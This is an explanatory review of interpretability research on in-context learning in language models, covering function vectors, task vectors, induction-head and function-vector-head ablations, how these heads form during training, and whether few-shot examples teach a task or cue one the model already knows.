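The shuffled prompt keeps the words and the layout but no longer shows the relation. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many intact antonym prompts. They then ran a shuffled prompt, replaced that one head's output with its average, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

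```
effect of head a  =  P(sweet | shuffled prompt, output of a replaced by its antonym average)
                     −  P(sweet | shuffled prompt)
```

They averaged these effects over prompts and tasks and kept the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads as its function vector heads. The sum of their averages for the antonym task is the antonym function vector, and the same ten heads give a different vector for each other task.

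Todd and colleagues add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of another prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. The researchers counted only queries that the model gets right with ten proper examples, so 100% would match its accuracy with those examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
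|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector can't just contain the answer, because it is an average over prompts with many different answers. It also has much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the layers after it help produce the answer. The vector also works in prompts without arrows. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

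Even so, the vector doesn't capture everything the examples provide. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, it works over 30 points better with shuffled examples than with none, so the examples must supply something besides the relation, perhaps the layout and the expected kind of answer.

The ten function vector heads attend mainly to the examples' answers, as reader heads do, so attention patterns would not distinguish the two kinds. Both kinds also output a weighted sum of value vectors, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) points out that removing one example can change the weights on all the others. A reader head's output is useful because the query determines which labels get the most weight. A function vector head's output remains useful after averaging over many queries, so at least part of it does not depend on which example the query resembles.

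### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports a similar result with a simpler method. The method takes the whole residual stream at the final arrow instead of the output of selected heads, and overwrites the stream in the new prompt instead of adding to it.

For the antonym prompt, the first run would contain the examples and a dummy query, say "tall ->". The researchers save the stream at the last arrow after some middle layer as the task vector. The second run contains only "salty ->". At the same layer, they replace the stream at the arrow with the saved vector, then run the remaining layers. Because "salty" and the examples never appear in the same run, no head can compare them.

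Across 18 tasks and seven models of up to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept around 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy. Without examples or a task vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the later layers use the examples when they are available. They gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising, the model capitalised 77% of the time, although it had given the next letter 92% of the time in an ordinary run. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

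For these tasks, then, the model does not need to match the query to individual examples. But it already learned these relations in training, so the vector may only have to indicate which one to apply. When Hendel and colleagues translated the French-to-English vector into vocabulary words, "English" was among the top ten.

A vector for the foo and bar prompt would have to hold two classes and the arbitrary label of each, which is closer to a small lookup table. None of their four groups of tasks (letters and lists, translation, grammar and word meaning, facts) requires this. Zheng and colleagues saw no convergence on a single vector in the categorisation task, which is a reason to doubt that every few-shot prompt compresses so well.

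### Removing the induction heads

Function vectors show that a summary of the task can be enough to make a model perform it. The ablation studies give conflicting results on whether few-shot answers normally depend on such a summary.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argued that induction heads are important for in-context learning, based on experiments with Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked every head by its prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens. They then disabled the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads) by replacing each head's output with its average over unrelated text. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers.

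Their main tasks use the labels Foo and Bar. In the letter tasks, a sequence with a pattern (X H X H) is a Foo and a random one (Z E W F) is a Bar. In the word tasks, which are similar to the 2022 template task, a fruit followed by an animal is a Foo and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is a Bar. For the two-class version, the researchers left out examples that shared a word with the query, such as "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark", so that the model could not answer by copying their labels. A four-class version adds two more kinds of pair. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ten examples for two classes and twenty for four.

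| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two classes | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four classes | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two classes | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
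| InternLM2, word pairs, four classes | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

The decrease of "up to ~32%" in the paper's abstract is the 31.6 points that Llama lost on repeated letters when about ten heads were removed. InternLM2 lost no more than 18.2 points on any task at that level of removal. Removing random heads lowered scores far less in both models.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. Removing the top 1% of heads in Llama cut that improvement by 63.8% when the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews it cut the improvement by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. When the labels were Foo and Bar, removing the top heads lowered accuracy by around 20% on the three tasks where the intact Llama performed better than chance.

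Another experiment kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of its own kind. Blocking this attention in 1% of the heads lowered both models' performance about as much as removing those heads did. In InternLM2, blocking it in 3% of the heads lowered performance more than removing them did. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads work by induction.

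The experiment can't distinguish a head that retrieves particular labels from one that summarises them all. Every label in these prompts follows a colon, so at the final colon the block hides all the labels, whether or not they match the query. This would disrupt both kinds of head equally.

### Removing the function vector heads

Crosbie and Shutova did not look for function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads of 12 models twice, once by attention on repeated random tokens and once by Todd and colleagues' shuffled-prompt test. They removed the top 1% to 20% of heads on each list and compared the result with removing random heads. They used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy, so a head could not look important just because it suited the tasks used to find it.

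The top induction heads and the top function vector heads are mostly different. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by each score had no head in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But in most of the models, the top function vector heads still ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This complicates the ablations. Removing the top 10% of induction heads also removes a function vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction, but removing the top 5% does not. In the first round of experiments, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, which still hurt it more than removing random heads. As researchers removed more heads, the two effects converged, which would happen if the two ablations increasingly removed the same heads.

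Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second round in which they kept heads in the top 2% by function vector score when removing induction heads, and heads in the top 2% by induction score when removing function vector heads. Under this rule, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still did a lot of damage, and the gap widened with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

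The exclusion rule spares only the top 2%, and the function vector heads that remained on the list could still have fairly high induction scores. The result is good evidence that these tasks can be done without the very best literal matchers, as long as the function vector heads stay, but weaker evidence that they can be done without matching of any kind.

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Many of them had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

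They suggest that induction is a stepping stone, a simpler mechanism that some heads stop using once a better one is available. This doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads whose induction scores fall may do induction along with something else, which would lower their scores because their attention has more than one use. They find this harder to reconcile with the second round of ablations, in which function vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still mattered a great deal.

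### Why the results differ

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict with earlier work to the choice of measure. That is plausible for Olsson and colleagues, who measured the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. But Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy on few-shot prompts, as Yin and Steinhardt did, so the choice of measure can't explain that conflict.

Later work helps explain why the loss measure favours induction heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed 9% of the heads of each kind from models of about three billion parameters and recorded the loss at every position in a text. The extra loss from removing function vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, whereas the extra loss from removing induction heads kept growing with position.

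Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing function vector heads adds 0.3 nats of loss at both the 50th and the 500th token. The difference between the two positions doesn't change, so the measure shows no effect. If removing induction heads adds 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the measure falls by 0.2. The measure cancels out the kind of damage caused by removing function vector heads, even where that damage is larger.

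Overlap between the lists may explain part of the conflict over accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function vector heads, so they may have removed some. But they removed only the top 1% and 3% of heads in the induction ranking, and function vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's models typically ranked lower than that. Unless Llama-3-8B is unusual, overlap alone seems unlikely to explain why removing ten heads lowered accuracy by 31.6 points. Model size does not explain it either, since the models in which induction heads mattered so much are larger than any of the other twelve.

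Differences between the tasks seem a better explanation. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. A typical answer there is an opposite, a capital city or a past tense, so copying a label from an example would usually give the wrong word. Crosbie and Shutova's main tasks have two or four fixed labels, all of them in the prompt, which suits a head that copies.

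The letter tasks may also need induction for a reason that has nothing to do with the examples. To tell X H X H from Z E W F, the model has to notice that a letter has come back, and an induction head at the second X attends to the H that followed the first. Removing such heads could keep the model from recognising the pattern in the query itself. The word pairs contain no such repetition, and with two classes and ten examples, the loss of the top 1% cost Llama only 3.2 points. (With five examples it cost 11 points, so the letters can't be the whole story.)

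How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it acquired its layers. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 36-layer model with two others trained on the same text. One was a grown model, which starts training with four layers and repeatedly duplicates the middle four until it has 36. The other was a looped model, which runs one block of eight layers twice in each pass. Both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model. Their few-shot scores fell further when Kapl and colleagues removed larger fractions of those heads, with the same exclusions as Yin and Steinhardt.

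In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that formed before the first duplication and were copied from layer to layer as the model grew. Still, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot scores more than removing induction heads did in all three models, which supports Yin and Steinhardt's main finding on a new set of models. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between the models could be due to chance.

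### What the rankings may miss

Both ablation studies choose their induction heads by measuring attention on repeated random tokens. These tokens have no classes to match, so a good reader head could score poorly and not be chosen.

It could also miss the other list. Suppose a reader copies "bar" when the query is a complaint and "foo" when it is a compliment. Its average output over a balanced set of prompts is half "foo" and half "bar". Inserting that average into a shuffled prompt favours neither label, so the reader's function vector score is about zero, no matter how much the model's answers depend on that reader. Averaging makes the score good at finding summaries, but it also removes whatever a head contributes by responding to the particular query.

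Few-shot accuracy holds up when Yin and Steinhardt remove induction heads, but the heads that retrieve earlier examples may still be in place. Their result compares heads that perform literal induction with heads that summarise the task, and heads that retrieve examples by class may belong to neither group.

The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. The head reported in 2022 did well at both kinds of matching. Crosbie and Shutova saw something similar in the top-ranked head of Llama-3-8B, whose attention from the final colon of a word-pair prompt went mostly to labels, especially the correct one. But some of the top induction heads in Gao and Gao's smaller Llama seem to counteract the readers by keeping the gate closed.

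Crosbie and Shutova's results give mixed evidence on whether heads that match on class rank lower on random tokens than heads that match letters. In InternLM2, removing the top 3% of heads instead of the top 1% made almost no difference on repeated letters (73.4% to 72.5%) but a large one on word pairs with four classes (67.9% to 41.3%), which would fit that explanation. But the same change barely mattered for word pairs with two classes. And in Llama, removing 3% was no worse than removing 1% on sentences labelled Foo and Bar, the prompts most like those of the reader-head studies.

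Some researchers use a different rule. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) follows Cho and colleagues in counting a head as an induction head if it is in the top 5% for attention to the examples' labels. This rule would include the readers, but also function vector heads and any head that attends to all labels alike. Other work, such as *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), keeps the older test, in this case scoring heads on a sequence of 1,000 common tokens given twice. Two papers on "induction heads" may therefore be about largely different heads.

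The list of function vector heads has similar problems. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far a head's output departs from a predicted average, instead of searching for heads by patching. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) splits the function vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers". (These writers are not the writer heads that store classes at label tokens.) If some heads on the list oppose others, removing them all at once shows only their net effect.

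A fairer comparison would rank heads by how much more they attend to matching labels than to mismatched ones, then remove the highest-ranked ones, except for any that are also among the top heads on the other two lists. It would need to include both tasks with arbitrary labels and tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt.

### How general the summary is

If function vector heads carry a summary of the task, that summary should stay much the same when the task is presented in a different form. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect. They presented each relation as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples involving French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

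Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts produced nearly perpendicular function vectors for the same relation. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, vectors from the same type of question were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the type of question affected the vector more than the relation did.

The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs were similar across prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In each model, at most four of the top 20 heads of this kind were also among the top 20 function vector heads.

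One of their tests again uses "salty" as the query, this time after three antonym examples and then two translations into French. Llama gave a probability of 49% to "sa" (the start of the French "salé") and 2% to "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues then added antonym vectors taken from each format. The table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points.

| Format that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
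|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts made the first pieces of French words more likely, presumably "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice prompts did the same for the bracket that opens an answer such as "(a)". Each vector had therefore stored the answer's language or format as well as its content.

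Todd and colleagues had found their vectors robust to changes in format, but the changes they tested were smaller. Across 20 templates with different prefixes and separators, the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. Replacing "->" with another separator alters a prompt much less than turning an open question into a multiple-choice one.

The concept vectors are more consistent but weaker. When the formats matched, function vectors changed the answers more, and patching from one format into another still identified the function vector heads. These models therefore have a more abstract representation of "opposite", but their few-shot answers seem to depend mainly on the heads that mix the relation with its format.

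An instruction is a bigger change of form, because it contains no examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They followed Todd and colleagues' procedure but used irrelevant text instead of shuffled answers. In the best models, adding the vector to a prompt without examples or instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

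The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples were mostly different, with 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap is small but larger than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from one type of prompt using heads chosen with the other. The vectors were usually better when the heads were chosen with instructions and the vector was built from examples than the other way round. The heads that matter most for few-shot prompts are therefore of limited use when the task is given as an instruction.

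Davidson and colleagues caution that their method can't rule out a shared representation elsewhere in the model. But if function vector heads represented the task however the prompt conveyed it, the same heads should have ranked at the top of both lists. Most function vector heads seem to be specialised for reading examples, which makes them more like reader heads than the idea of a task summary suggests.

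## How these heads form during training

Reader heads and function vector heads both come from training that only rewards predicting the next token. Looking back through a text improves those predictions, especially where the text repeats a name or format that is new to the model. The simplest way of looking back is induction, which Olsson and colleagues found appears suddenly and early in training.

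### The phase change

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) tracks 34 transformers through training. For roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens, the loss at the 500th token of a text is less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. By about 5 billion tokens, the gap has grown to roughly 0.4 nats, and it stays there for the rest of training in both small and large models. Induction heads form in the same window, which for the large models is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. One-layer models don't form induction heads or show this improvement.

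This phase change is large enough to show up as a bump in the overall training loss. It doesn't coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and small models trained on a different dataset also go through it.

Predictions for individual tokens change as expected from induction. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "The Dursleys" is four tokens long and occurs several times. During the phase change, the model becomes much better at predicting the last of the four. It becomes worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

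The timing alone shows only a correlation. Olsson and colleagues' altered architecture, which let one-layer models develop in-context learning, gives stronger evidence. Each head in it learns a number s between 0 and 1 and uses it to blend neighbouring keys:

```
new key at j  =  s × (key at j)  +  (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)
```

With this change, models with two or more layers also develop in-context learning earlier than usual. This suggests that induction heads are the main cause, because if there were other major causes, part of the improvement might have stayed at its usual time.

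Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as weak for large models, where the change made less difference. They also warn that a shared cause could explain the coincidence. At this point in training, a model may be learning to use one layer's output in another, which induction requires but which would also make other mechanisms possible. The one-layer result counts against this explanation in small models, since a single attention layer has no earlier attention layer whose output it could use. The result can't rule out the explanation in large models, for which they had only 15 training checkpoints.

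The steady gap of 0.4 nats can also mislead. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling throughout training, and a lower loss is probably harder to reduce further, so the model may need new mechanisms to keep the gap constant. The case that induction heads produce most in-context learning is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

### Data that favour retrieval

A model doesn't have to look back through the prompt for an answer it has already memorised. After training on enough text about Harry Potter, for example, it can predict "Potter" from "Harry" alone. Chan and colleagues showed in 2022 that whether training produces retrieval or memorisation depends partly on the data. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) describes their experiment, in which a 12-layer transformer saw a series of labelled images and then had to label another.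 Chan and colleagues varied the distribution of image classes and found which properties encouraged retrieval.

Reddy reproduced the main effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a classifier. Its inputs are vectors instead of images. Each sequence has eight labelled items followed by a target to classify. The items come from hundreds of classes, which share 32 labels. In most of the experiments, the target's class also appears among the eight items, so the network can either memorise the label of every class or find the matching item and copy its label.

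Accuracy on the training data can't show whether the network memorized the labels or retrieves them from the sequence. To test retrieval, Reddy gave the network new classes with randomly assigned labels, which it could not have memorized. Another test gave familiar classes different labels from the ones they had in training, so the network would answer with the old label if it relied on memory and the new label if it retrieved. To test memory, Reddy used targets whose class was unlikely to be in the sequence, so the network could usually label them only from memory.

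Retrieval became more likely when there were more classes, when items of the same class varied more, and when the data were burstier, meaning that a class occurred several times in the same sequence. Each of these changes also weakened memory. Reddy explains this as a race between the two methods. Numerous or varied classes take longer to memorise, and repeated classes make retrieval easier to learn. Once either method has brought the loss close to zero, further training does little to develop the other. If some training sequences lacked the target's class, retrieval could not solve them, and the network always ended up using memory.

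When the frequency of a class was inversely proportional to its rank, a few classes were common and many were rare, and the network both memorised the common ones and learned retrieval. With a steeper distribution, the rare classes contributed too little to the loss to encourage retrieval. Language has a similar long tail of rare words, and it is also bursty. For example, a minor character's surname may be rare in the training text as a whole but occur on every other page of one novel.

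This helps explain why a language model would learn to search its context, but it explains less about how the model learns to match by meaning. In Reddy's usual setting, two items of the same class have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, while items of different classes have a similarity near zero. The head can therefore compare items almost as they are. A head can't match two complaints this way if they have no words in common.

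### Which part forms first

Retrieval also appeared abruptly in Reddy's network, but only after the network had slowly learned to guess among the labels in the sequence, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8 if those labels are all different. Then, almost at once, the first layer began to attend from each label to the item before it, the second began to attend from the target to the right label, and accuracy jumped.

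The slow start seems to matter. Reddy removed it by using only as many labels as each sequence contained, so guessing among them gave no advantage. Only two of six runs then learned to retrieve, and the others settled on a worse solution. Induction needs several parts that are of little use alone, but once the network learns to favour labels from the sequence, improving its attention helps.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed the same process mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their model has two attention layers and a linear output layer, and it must give the label that a repeated item had earlier in the sequence. They prove that, if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can move the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In experiments, three of the 19 grew substantially,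 and together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only those three to change, the head formed slightly faster.

They then proved the order in which the three appear and how long each takes as the number of item-label pairs, N, grows:

| Order | What the model learns | Time grows with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output layer: copy whatever label the second attention layer has retrieved | N |
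| 2 | Second attention layer: attend from the query to the label that holds a matching item | N² |
| 3 | First attention layer: attend from each label to the item before it | N² |

The parts therefore form in the reverse of the order in which they run. An untrained attention layer averages everything it can attend to. The right label makes up roughly 1/N of that average, so copying the average to the output improves the model's predictions somewhat. This corresponds to Reddy's slow start. Next, the second layer can begin to match, because the first layer's average already gives each label a faint trace of its own item. That trace is also only about 1/N as strong, and the two weak signals multiply, which accounts for the N². Once these two parts are in place, training strongly pushes the first layer to attend correctly, and it quickly does.

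Doubling the number of pairs should make an induction head take about four times as long to form. Muşat and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that bursty data may help by bringing related items closer together, which would shorten the context the model effectively has to search. The proof also assumes that the query matches the last pair and that all the vectors are perpendicular, so it applies to literal matching in an idealised setting.

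### When the prompt does not contain the answer

Copying doesn't work if the answer is missing from the examples, as in the antonym prompt. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, adapted Reddy's network to this case. They used three tasks, each of which assigns labels to items differently. A prompt has four examples from one task, followed by a query item that isn't in any of the examples. The network has to work out which task the examples come from and then give the query's label in that task.

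With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention pattern changed at each:

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the labels |

In phase 1, the network ignores the examples and guesses among the query's three possible labels. In phase 2, it uses the labels in the prompt without checking which item each belongs to. The labels alone can sometimes determine the answer. Suppose there are only two tasks, the queried item is "foo" in one and "bar" in the other, and no two items share a label within a task. If another item in the prompt is labeled "foo", the answer must be "bar". With K items to choose from, four examples determine the answer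 this way with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess. Accuracy should then be 79% for eight items and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this attention pattern came very close to these predictions.

The network uses the pairing of items and labels only in phase 3. Its first layer then works like the previous-token head in induction. The second layer collects information from the labels, but its output isn't a copy of any of them. Because the same three tasks recur throughout training, the network can store all the answers in its weights and use the examples to choose among those answers. This is closer to how function vector heads work than to how reader heads work.

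With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly. One head came to ignore the context, while the other showed the label-only pattern at around step 30,000 and later developed something like the phase 3 pattern. A smooth loss curve in a large model therefore doesn't rule out abrupt changes in individual heads.

Minegishi and colleagues also looked for these patterns in GPT2-XL, using 872 film-review prompts with two examples each. Attention from the labels to their own reviews was strongest in the early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was higher in the middle and later layers. This agrees with the information flow that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. The measurements, averaged over all the heads in a fully trained model, show a similar arrangement by layer but not whether it formed in similar phases.

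### Matching by class in language models

Gao and Gao have some direct evidence on when language models begin to match by class. They tested published checkpoints from different stages of training in the OLMo-2 family of models, six for the 1-billion-parameter model and five for the 7-billion-parameter one. They used the same prompts as in their study of the gate, each with four examples whose labels either repeat or are all different.

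| Behaviour | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a label when labels repeat | From the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | From the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
| Usually withholds a label when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion tokens | From the first checkpoint |
| Prefers the label of the matching class when none repeats | Never | By 630 billion tokens |

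They conclude that models learn to copy first, then to withhold an answer, and finally to match by class. Neither model shows the whole sequence. The smaller one learns to withhold answers after it learns to copy, but it never learns to match. The larger one already copies and withholds answers at its first checkpoint, and learns to match later. Each figure comes from only thirty prompts, and at 630 billion tokens the larger model was right on about 20 of them. The test for matching also uses prompts without repeated labels, on which a closed gate suppresses the readers, so it could detect them only after they have formed.

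The larger model began to match by class well after the point in training when Olsson and colleagues' models had formed induction heads. This fits Nanda's guess that heads start with literal matching and later match more loosely, although Gao and Gao did not track individual heads to see whether the same ones changed. Function vector heads also appear later than induction heads.

Gao and Gao trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial language to see whether training would build the whole circuit from scratch. Each of the language's 48 words belongs to two of eight hidden classes. A sentence is three words that have exactly one class in common, so the class depends on the combination of words, as it does in the foo and bar prompt. Every prompt uses newly drawn labels, so memorising them doesn't help.

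The models learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 steps, and ended with margins near 10 nats. They developed recognisable versions of the parts found in Qwen. Replacing what a label token stored changed the margin by 7–11 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer read the stored information. The models had therefore learned, without being designed to, to store the class at a label token and look it up.

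These models lacked a gate. They answered equally well whether or not any label repeated, and no direction at the final arrow reliably distinguished the two kinds of prompt. This makes sense, because retrieval always gave the right answer in their training data. Gao and Gao then trained five more models on data in which retrieval gave the right answer only when labels repeated. In half of the prompts, no label repeated and the correct answer was a random label that none of the examples had used.

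Four of the five learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and about 2 without. Adding or subtracting the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt gave mixed results:

| Model | Repeated labels, pushed towards "unique" | Unique labels, pushed towards "repeated" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 → 0.7 | 1.8 → 1.8 |
| B | 9.0 → 1.1 | 2.3 → 8.0 |
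| C | 8.7 → 8.1 | 2.0 → 4.0 |
| D | 8.7 → 7.3 | 2.0 → 2.9 |

Random pushes of the same size also lowered the margin on repeated labels, to between 5.8 and 8.2 nats, so the direction clearly closed the gate only in models A and B. The direction is part of the signal but probably not all of it. The experiment makes Gao and Gao's explanation of the gate more plausible, but it can't show that Qwen has a gate for that reason.

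The origin of the brake heads is less clear. Gao and Gao expected further training on prompts with many examples to strengthen them, because a bias towards recent labels is harmful there. They trained one copy of Qwen for 400 steps on such prompts and a second copy on prompts with few examples. Ablating the brake heads afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the first copy and 1.44 in the second, about as much as before the training. Ablating the reader heads, however, did about three times as much damage as before in both copies.

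Some heads also seem to form in the same places in different models during training. In the two Qwen3 models with 36 layers, the five strongest readers have the same layer and head numbers, and so do the five strongest brakes. Gao and Gao cannot tell whether the cause is the initial weights, the order of the training data or something about the task.

### More induction without better few-shot answers

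If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that encourages them should improve few-shot answers. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on either ordinary text or the same text mixed with copying exercises. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Depending on the version of the training, the repeated tokens came in the same order, in reverse, or in an order that varied at random from one exercise to the next. At the start of training, an exercise came before half the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

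The copying exercises reliably increased induction-head activity but hardly changed few-shot accuracy. At the smallest model size, the best of the three versions used reversed copies and averaged 22.5% on 14 standard benchmarks, against 22.7% for ordinary text alone. The best version used same-order copies at 0.5 billion parameters (23.9% against 23.6%) and both orders at 1 billion (24.3% against 24.2%). On simple tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text did best.

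Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. This hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads did, so the models were using the high-scoring heads. The models trained only on ordinary text, whose induction heads were less active, had the largest relative loss. The exercises seem to have spread induction over more heads, so losing the strongest ones mattered less. A high induction score is therefore evidence that a head can copy, but it doesn't measure how much the model depends on that head.

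The benchmark averages are weak evidence that the extra heads are useless. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests where guessing scores 25%, so models this small have little room to show an improvement. The exercises also reward only literal copying. A model can repeat 20 random tokens perfectly without recognising that two sentences are both complaints, so more practice at copying need not produce more heads that recognise such similarities.

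## Whether few-shot performance is learning or cueing

When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they left open whether few-shot examples teach a model a new task or help it identify one it already knows. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), they defined in-context learning as using knowledge from pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) to infer and perform a new task from the context alone. This definition allows for both possibilities.

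Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning, because a prompt could supply several different things. It could show which labels go with classes the model already knows. For example, a model that can already tell complaints from compliments would pick up only that "bar" goes with complaints. The prompt could also supply a new class distinction, so that the model divides inputs in a way it could not before, or a new procedure for getting from examples to answers that the weights did not contain. Evidence for a new pairing of classes with labels is not evidence for a new distinction or procedure, and much of the dispute comes from treating the three as the same.

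### The case for cueing

Reynolds and McDonell argued in 2021 that examples often serve to locate a task the model has already learned. Xie and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in the same year. They treated the training text as a mixture of many hidden tasks and in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which of them produced the prompt. If the examples are independent of one another once the task is fixed, then:

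```
P(task | examples)  ∝  P(task) × P(example 1 | task) × P(example 2 | task) × …
```

Suppose a prompt pairs film reviews with "positive" and "negative", and each example is five times as likely if the task is to judge sentiment as it is if the task is something else. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, four examples make sentiment 5⁴, or 625, times as likely as the alternative. The model then does what it learned to do for sentiment in training, so the examples identify the task but don't teach the model how to perform it.

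According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, Xie and colleagues studied this question with a small synthetic dataset and concluded that examples help a model locate a task, while the ability to do it comes from pretraining. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if the pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, a model can identify one of them from a limited number of examples, even though a string of examples looks quite unlike the text it trained on. In their analysis, in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Their theorem covers only tasks in the mixture, so it can't show what a model does with other tasks.

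*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known experimental support for cueing. The researchers tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with sixteen examples in each prompt. They used both the ordinary (direct) method and the channel method, which scores the text given the label. They then replaced every example's label with a random one from the permitted labels. In nearly all the models, this lowered performance by at most 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

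With two classes, about half of the random labels are still right, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement that examples normally give. On classification tasks, its score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples.

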